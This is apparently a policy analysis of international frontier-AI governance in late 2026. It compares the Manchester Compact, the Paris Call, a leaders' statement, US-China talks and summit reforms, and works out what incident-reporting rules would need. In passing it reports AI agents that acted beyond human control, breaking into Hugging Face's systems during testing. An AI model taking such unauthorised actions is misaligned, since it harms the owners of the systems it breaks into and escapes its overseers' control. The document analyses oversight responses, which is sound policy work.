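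AISI's measurements of hacking ability give some idea of how fast AI is advancing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. The Manchester summit is due to meet almost exactly a year after Burnham's announcement. Over that year, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long with an eight-month doubling time (2^(12/8)), or about 5.3 times as long with a five-month doubling time. These figures concern only hacking and do not show how soon AI could do all the work of AI research.

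Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that investigators had not established who was responsible and that Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports. The rise could partly reflect more organisations recognising and reporting these attacks. People using AI to carry out attacks is also a different problem from AI acting without human control, and rules that reduce one may do little about the other.

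### The road from Miami to Manchester

Burnham had first outlined the plan at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, where he presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world. He pointed to the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed principles for each country to implement, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. He wanted to do the same for AI, with global principles and standards on transparency and access.

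The financial example shows that countries can apply common rules without a treaty. But in 2008 the governments that had to act were already in a crisis, and their regulators had legal powers over banks. The worst predicted harms from frontier AI have not happened, and few governments have a regulator that can inspect a developer.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech on 12 October that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. He also said that AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of where technical standards needed to progress, and that the government would legislate wherever necessary (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

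AISI is next due to publish details of new international standards, which governments would discuss at the G20 meeting in Miami, under the American presidency. Britain would then try to complete the Compact at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. King Charles, who had convened a meeting on AI in September, was to host another on AI principles in the week of the announcement.

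The main attraction of the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China, but this also gives each a chance to weaken the text, because the group works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Consensus is somewhat flexible, since the leaders at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 adopted a declaration despite a US boycott. But a Compact adopted that way would not include the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

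Beijing also has reason to doubt Britain's claim to be an honest broker between China and the United States. On the day of his UN speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the US Department of War on military AI.

### The September statement and the Paris Call

Norway and Finland had already started a separate initiative. On 21 September, the day before Burnham's speech, they issued a joint statement with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

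The leaders called for three things:

- companies should accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold

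The leaders' statement goes further than the Manchester guardrails on testing and institutions, since Burnham's plan does not mention mandatory testing or a new body. However, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, told Politico that he preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but did not want countries to reject the idea just because it would be part of the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up because they are more focused than the UN.

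The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, called Britain "noticeably absent" but suggested that it could strengthen its position by helping to coordinate middle powers. It also described the statement as a possible sign that these countries were building the networks they needed. Britain does not appear to have explained its absence. It may have wanted to keep its G20 plan separate, or to avoid siding against Washington before a summit that needs American agreement.

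The two plans have since moved closer. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers agreed on 12 November to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce each other. They also planned for AISI and its Norwegian counterpart to work more closely on testing.

Three days earlier, France had launched its own plan, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss it. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. All of these countries except France had also signed the September statement. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating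 frontier models and managing their risks, and call for quick results on incident reporting and verification.

The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. Google, Meta and the US government did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussion. The Paris Call still has one advantage over the September statement, because two of the leading American developers signed it. The companies can make or withdraw these promises without the US government's consent.

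### What Washington and Beijing are doing

The United States and China have preferred bilateral talks. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios described both in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

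Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the US government could send that warning only if it knew about the incident and was willing to admit it. The announcement did not include shared safety tests or limits on development.

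On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The public could still learn more from an outside auditor than it has from the companies' Seoul promises, depending on what the auditor may inspect and publish. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

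China made its main proposal for a permanent institution earlier, in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI, and did not propose inspections of developers. The plan is closer to the Group of 77's priorities at the UN than to the September statement. A government could join for the training and technology without accepting any limit on frontier models.

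| Plan | Members | Content | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Control, transparency, independent checks, public benefit | None specified | Proposed; Britain wants agreement in November 2027 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible institution | None | Issued on 21 September 2026; open to other leaders |
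| Paris Call | Six countries and ten AI companies, with support from research groups | Common evaluation, incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms | None; no shared risk limits | Agreed on 9 November 2026 |
| US–China dialogue | United States and China | Talks on advanced AI and a channel for incidents | None announced | Announced in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Six American companies and the president | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees | None in law | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
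| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join | Access, development, coordination of rules | None in the original proposal | Proposed by China in July 2025 |

### What an agreement on incident reporting must specify

Four of these plans include incident reporting, among them the bilateral agreement between the United States and China. Reporting is also cheaper for a developer than a pause. After the Hugging Face attack, UK Parliament published a letter asking ministers what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether they were adequate. The government has since said it is considering legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents.

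A promise to be "quick to report" would not be enough. A working agreement would have to settle at least the following:

1. What counts as an incident. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, whereas AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its own agents. A rule limited to actual damage would miss the second case, although it held much the same lesson.
2. Who must report. Developers are the obvious answer, but AISI was the tester in its incident and Hugging Face was the victim in OpenAI's. Each may know something that the others do not.
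3. Who receives the report. The developer, the victim and the computers involved may be in three countries, so the first authority needs a duty to warn the others.
4. When the clock starts. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, and an AI rule could copy that deadline.
5. What the report contains. Investigators need to know which model acted, what tools and access it had, and which safeguards were off. Developers would have to keep the logs.
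6. Who may read it. A public report could teach attackers a method, but a report that stays with one ministry cannot warn another country's hospitals.
7. How anyone would discover an unreported incident, and what the penalty would be.
8. What happens next, such as who can order a developer to stop a test until it has fixed the cause.

The fourth point is hard to get right because it depends on when the 24 hours start. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A 24-hour limit counted from the end of the attack would have expired six days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Counting from discovery would be fairer, but it would give developers a reason not to look for incidents, so the agreement would also need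 to require them to monitor their agents.

Penalties depend on the chance of getting caught. In this invented example, reporting an incident costs a company £4 million in lost business. If it hides the incident and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If someone does find out, with probability q, it loses the same £4 million and pays a fine of F million pounds. Hiding then costs q(4 + F) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

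F > 4(1 − q) / q

The fine must exceed £16 million if investigators discover one in five hidden incidents, £4 million if they discover half, and £1 million if they discover four in five. Requiring victims to report and protecting employees who speak up would raise the share they discover, so governments could rely on much smaller fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a safety framework would deter a company in this example only if hidden incidents were nearly always discovered.

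### Starting without the United States or China

If either power refuses to join, the other governments must decide whether an agreement is still worth having.

Supporters of a smaller agreement can point to how long a wider deal takes. Burnham does not think the world can wait until November 2027, and at New Delhi governments won American and Chinese support with a text that did not mention safety. A smaller group could adopt the incident rules above within months. Even a few members would benefit, since a warning from Singapore helps a bank in Norway whether or not the United States has signed.

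Developers also want customers in these countries. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia all required the same outside tests before release, a company would have to pass them or give up a large part of its market. The EU already applies its AI Act to American companies that sell there. Once a developer has paid for the tests, it has a reason to want its competitors at home to face the same rule, which could change the politics in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not, which suggests that American companies may take part in an agreement without their government.

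One precedent for beginning without the great powers is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Canada and Norway helped lead the negotiations, and the treaty took effect without the United States, Russia or China. The comparison is imperfect because the countries that signed had mines to give up, while most middle powers have no frontier models.

Opponents argue that an agreement without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates that the UN panel cited. Including just one of them would not solve the problem, because neither is likely to accept limits that the other has refused. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement among other countries does not change the best move for either.

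Washington could also retaliate. Fortune reported that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in 2026. A government that can block access to a model can punish other countries for rules it dislikes, and Britain would risk losing the access that AISI's tests depend on.

The most serious objection concerns recursive self-improvement, the danger in AISI's letter. Pre-release tests work because developers want to sell their models, but recursive self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, with models that the company may not sell for months, if ever. A British or European regulator can keep a product off its market, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas or Shanghai. It could demand information about internal models as a condition of selling the public ones, much as California's law covers internal use, but a company that expected its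 internal models to give it a decisive lead might choose to give up the foreign market.

Some campaigners think the debate over a new agreement distracts from laws that already exist. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide deal would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The EU could do part of this on its own, but most of the developers' staff and computers are under American jurisdiction, so prosecuting their executives would depend mainly on the United States.

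The case for starting early on incident reporting, shared tests and conditions on sales is therefore good, because these measures help the countries that adopt them and leave room for others to join. The case is weak for limits on how fast or how far developers may go, because those need both the United States and China to take part, and a way for each to check the other's compliance.

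## How the forums compare and how they might be reformed

The forums differ in who belongs to them, who sets their agendas and what effect their decisions have. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| Forum | Members | United States and China | Who sets the agenda | Form of agreement | Who checks it | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Both attend; China did not endorse the Seoul texts, nor the US the Paris one | The host | Declarations; voluntary commitments by companies | No official body | Main subject at Bletchley, minor since Paris |
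| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | US in, China out | The members, with Britain coordinating | Joint tests and guidance | Members compare results; nobody enforces the guidance | Central |
| UN panel and dialogue | All 193 UN members | Both in; the US voted against the panel's appointment | The General Assembly, the panel and the dialogue's co-chairs | Reports and summaries | No one | One of many subjects; no military AI |
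| ITU | 194 states | Both in | Member states; companies propose many standards | Voluntary standards; a binding treaty on radio | A board considers radio disputes; nobody polices the AI standards | Marginal |
| WIPO | Almost every state | Both in | Member states | Binding treaties, none specific to AI | Mostly the members themselves | Outside its remit |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20 | Both in, if they agree | Britain, as G20 president in 2027 | A text with no legal force | Not specified | Main subject |

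No forum in the table can order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The strongest rules are the ITU's on radio and WIPO's on copyright. Countries have a selfish reason to follow the radio rules, because a country that ignored them would cause interference for its own users too. That resembles the stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. The ITU and WIPO also have permanent staff, budgets and voting procedures, which the summits lack.

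The institutes do the most detailed work on frontier models, but China does not take part. The UN, the ITU and WIPO include both the United States and China but spend little time on frontier risk. The Manchester Compact would combine the two, if governments agree to it.

### Wide membership and specific commitments

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but only ten of those countries and the EU joined the statement on testing. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU planned to prepare proposals on risk thresholds. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the Paris statement, which had one short paragraph on safety. By 24 February 2026, 89 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which did not mention dangerous capabilities.

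While considering whether to host a summit, the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) noted in a discussion paper, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), that the Paris summit, unlike those at Bletchley and Seoul, did not concentrate on risks and safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is harsher and accuses the summit of "boosterism".

Larger forums have more trouble agreeing on demanding commitments, partly because more governments have to accept them. Suppose a draft includes a duty to test models before release, and each government has a 95% chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, the chance that ten governments all accept is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 28 governments it is 24%, for 58 it is 5%, and for 89 it is 1%. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the true odds don't fall this steeply. Governments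 also differ in importance, and persuading the United States to accept a testing duty may be harder than persuading 30 countries that have no frontier developers.

The number of signatories can't fully explain how the summit texts changed, because the hosts, their priorities and the American government also changed. The ministers' statement in Seoul had more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' declaration but was more specific about severe risk. India wanted a text about access that many countries could endorse, and its draft was already vague before most governments arrived in New Delhi.

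*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of the value of a clear scope. The protocol also shows how an agreement can start small and grow. A few dozen countries signed it at first, and every UN member eventually joined, partly because members restricted trade with outsiders and paid many of the poorer countries' costs. An agreement on frontier AI could offer similar inducements, such as access to markets or computing power. But the United States, which was among the first to sign the Montreal Protocol, has not shown similar enthusiasm for limits on AI.

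Large attendance does not guarantee wide influence. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts the number of participants in New Delhi at 600,000, but reports criticism that companies had captured the event and that organisers had physically excluded civil society.

### The Oxford proposals

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues published their memo in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work, and the 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio, staff of Google DeepMind and researchers from institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. They held a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. Not every author agreed with every recommendation.

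They thought that the first two summits had succeeded partly because they were informal, but that the series now depended too much on whether each host could organise a complex event quickly. The hosts so far had known a lot about frontier AI, but later ones might not.

Their main recommendation was to keep governing "advanced AI", roughly what the British government calls frontier AI, as the core of the series, because no other forum was dedicated to it. They proposed two tracks:

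- Track 1 would deal with the governance of frontier AI. A core group of governments would negotiate, with the leading developers taking part, possibly as observers.
- Track 2 would deal with uses of AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society. Many more countries would attend, and the host would set the agenda.

Governments would qualify for Track 1 through criteria such as their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, pool of experts or regulation. The memo's provisional list has 15 countries and the EU. It includes the United States and China but no African or Latin American country.

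The other proposals were meant to provide continuity between summits. Each host would add its own staff to a small permanent team. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate their plans as a "troika", which for 2027 would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. A committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year plan so that a new host could not drop unfinished work on topics such as risk thresholds.

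Track 1 countries would choose each host from among themselves two years ahead, voting on bids from a different region each time. Switzerland is not on the provisional list, so it could not have hosted in 2027 unless the core group had admitted it. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's argument that neutral venues help bring in the major powers.

Finally, summits would be annual, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to discuss new scientific findings, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. Henry de Zoete, a co-author who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and now co-directs AISI, wanted a summit every six months because companies had begun releasing new models quarterly. "We can't wait 12 months," he wrote after Paris, in a comment that AIGI, the Oxford initiative, reprinted in its newsletter. The next two gaps between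 summits were 12 and 16 months.

In July 2026, a partly different team reviewed the results in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the growth in participation and the early announcement of hosts up to 2028, but found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They repeated the case for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, none of which governments had fully adopted after a year and a half.

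### GovAI's three tests

A few weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at GovAI set out what would count as success in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. They wanted the summit series to secure its future, keep senior US and Chinese officials involved, and show progress on its safety commitments. Four of the five authors also worked on the Oxford memo, so the overlap between the two documents is not independent support for either.

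India has held a summit, Switzerland is preparing one and the Emirates plan another, so the series has continued. But Dennis and colleagues also wanted a focused scope, a regular schedule and a more transparent way of choosing hosts, and none of these exists yet. Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes free expression and privacy online, complains in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that Switzerland's role was confirmed only in New Delhi, and describes the Emirati plans as unconfirmed. The Swiss president did call the Emirates the 2028 host when he announced the Geneva summit, but no country voted on either host.

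American and Chinese engagement has been mixed. Both countries endorsed the main texts of the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. Of the two, only the United States endorsed those of Seoul, and only China endorsed that of Paris. Their delegations have also become less prominent. The American vice president spoke in Paris, but in New Delhi the speaker was the head of the White House science office. China used the Paris summit to launch a national association for AI safety and development. In New Delhi its delegation was smaller and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, though the Chinese New Year holiday may explain some of this.

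Dennis and colleagues had argued that the summit series was the only international forum on AI, apart from the UN, where China considered itself a founding member. That gave it a value the G7 or the OECD could not easily match. Since then, the United States and China have agreed to hold their own dialogue, and they rely less on the summits to talk to each other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes ambitions to build alternative institutions for governing AI. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would fit that description.

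The safety commitments have fared worst. Dennis and colleagues wanted more Chinese developers to sign the Seoul commitments and named Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. None of them signed, though two smaller Chinese companies did. At the New Delhi summit, companies made new commitments about data and languages. Four days after the summit ended, Anthropic's revised policy took effect without its earlier pledge to pause.

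Dennis and colleagues also hoped governments would keep supporting the International AI Safety Report and start new joint projects in the institutes' network. Both efforts continue, but with less American involvement. Dennis and colleagues thought preserving old commitments might matter more than strengthening them. The companies' record is poor even by that standard, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all loosened parts of their frameworks.

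### Keeping track of promises

No official body records whether governments and companies keep the promises they made at earlier summits. The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, found "clear frustration" with summits whose principles are not carried out.

After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society, promised to fill part of this gap. In *Building Momentum*, it said it would track progress on past and future summit commitments and hold regular calls before Geneva to share what it learns. It did not explain how it would decide whether a commitment had been kept. Publishing its evidence would help, since some of the companies it would judge are also its partners.

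Some promises are much easier to track than others. The ones below name who should do something and by when.

| Promise or stated aim | Made by | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the scientific report | Ministers in Seoul | Before the Paris summit | Bengio's team published it in January 2025 |
| Prepare proposals on risk thresholds | Ministers in Seoul | Before the Paris summit | A consultation and a discussion, but no agreed thresholds |
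| Publish a safety framework | 20 companies | The Paris summit | 12 have done so, xAI after the deadline |
| Publish combined data on how people use AI | 13 companies | The Geneva summit | Not yet due |

A promise to cooperate "as appropriate" cannot go in such a table, because no result would count as breaking it.

A count of published documents can also overstate the companies' progress, because it treats Cohere's framework, which came last in SaferAI's review, the same as Anthropic's, which came first. The frameworks therefore have to be read as well as counted, which METR and SaferAI have done. Checking whether companies follow them is harder, because much of the evidence is internal. Brookings reports that participants in the summer's meetings saw a need for independent evaluators beyond the government institutes and for more data on how AI performs in real use, though they recognised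 obstacles to collecting that data. Summit hosts could help by asking each company to report on its old promises before it announces new ones.

### The case against more structure

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues took the main objections to their plan seriously. A president or prime minister puts effort into a summit partly because it can serve national interests, and that effort gives negotiators leverage over companies and other governments. If a committee set the agenda years in advance, fewer leaders might want to host. France would probably have cared less about a summit it could not use to attract investment, and India less about one limited to models built in other countries.

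Formal procedures are also slow. Companies agreed to the Seoul commitments within about six months of Bletchley, without any permanent secretariat, while the UN took far longer to set up its panel and dialogue. A core group would first have to agree on its members, and every government narrowly excluded would have reason to object.

The risk of duplication has grown since the Oxford memo appeared. The UN now has a yearly dialogue and a scientific panel. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported that Ireland and Saudi Arabia had also announced global AI summits for 2026, though it expected those to be more regional. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador, argues that AI is too broad for a single institution or instrument, and that governments will have to live with some complexity, as they have in regulating engines over the past 200 years.

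Another objection to two tracks is that they would unfairly leave most of the world out of negotiations on frontier AI, even though its people would share the consequences of a failure. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues replied that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions, but those institutions have little say over frontier developers. They were also wary of building the summits around the institutes' network, since that could make China and others outside it feel excluded.

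A fixed core group could make it easier to block discussion of frontier risk. If the group set its agenda by consensus, the United States could keep binding limits off the agenda, whereas a host can now raise any subject it likes with the other governments.

These objections are strong against a large secretariat or a rigid agenda, but much weaker against a few permanent staff who keep records, publish progress on past promises and brief the next host. Such a staff would cost little and leave the host free to choose its own theme. A track on frontier AI would not duplicate the UN's work either, because the UN dialogue does not negotiate agreements and the UN panel does not test models. A summit that covers AI in general overlaps more with that work.

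### What Switzerland has planned for June 2027

The Swiss government has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the motto for the Geneva summit. BAKOM lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025. She will help shape the programme, bring in senior participants and suggest possible outcomes.

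The 2027 Geneva summit has a modest budget of about 6 million Swiss francs. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that, to limit costs, the Swiss government will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government and hopes for private money. The government is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors will not be allowed undue influence. That rule will matter if AI companies help pay for a meeting about the safety of their own products.

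The summit will take place back to back with the ITU's AI for Good. At this year's event, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, said he wanted to create stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports. This is close to the Oxford proposals, but the published plans cover only some of them.

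| Proposal of 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A core track on frontier AI | Not adopted; the Geneva priorities cover AI in general |
| Two levels of participation | Not adopted |
| A small permanent secretariat | Not adopted |
| Agendas coordinated across hosts | Partly; Switzerland prepared its bid with India, and the Emirates will co-chair |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Partly; the Emirates announced their 2028 summit in February 2026, without a vote |
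| A summit every year | Not met; 16 months separate New Delhi and Geneva |
| Technical meetings between summits | Partly; a series of "Road to Geneva" events, but no regular meetings of ministers and experts |
| Closer contact with the UN | Partly; through AI for Good |

Not all of the preparatory events so far have dealt with frontier risk. On 1 December, Indian and Swiss officials and researchers met in Bengaluru to discuss public AI infrastructure. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* lists secure data sharing, access to computing power and energy-efficient data centres among the subjects. The meeting brought successive hosts together, but it did not serve the purpose the Oxford authors had in mind of following up on earlier safety promises.

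In October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that they also wanted more resources and an explicit goal, so that the summit would work towards verifiable results. Rösti, by contrast, wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal.

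Their motions would require the government to work in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. In November the government said it was willing to accept them but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. That month it opposed a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) says it partly shared the aim.

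Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backs the accepted motions, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that he wants Geneva to do for AI what Basel has done for banking. The Basel Committee began in the 1970s with central banks and regulators from about a dozen rich countries, including the United States. Its standards have no legal force, but most countries with international banks have written them into national rules. The committee is a good precedent for a small group agreeing on details before others join in, provided the countries with the largest firms belong to the group from the start.

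The National Council has not yet voted on the motions. If it and the upper house both pass them, the Swiss government will have to argue for minimum standards in Geneva, but the other governments will be free to refuse.
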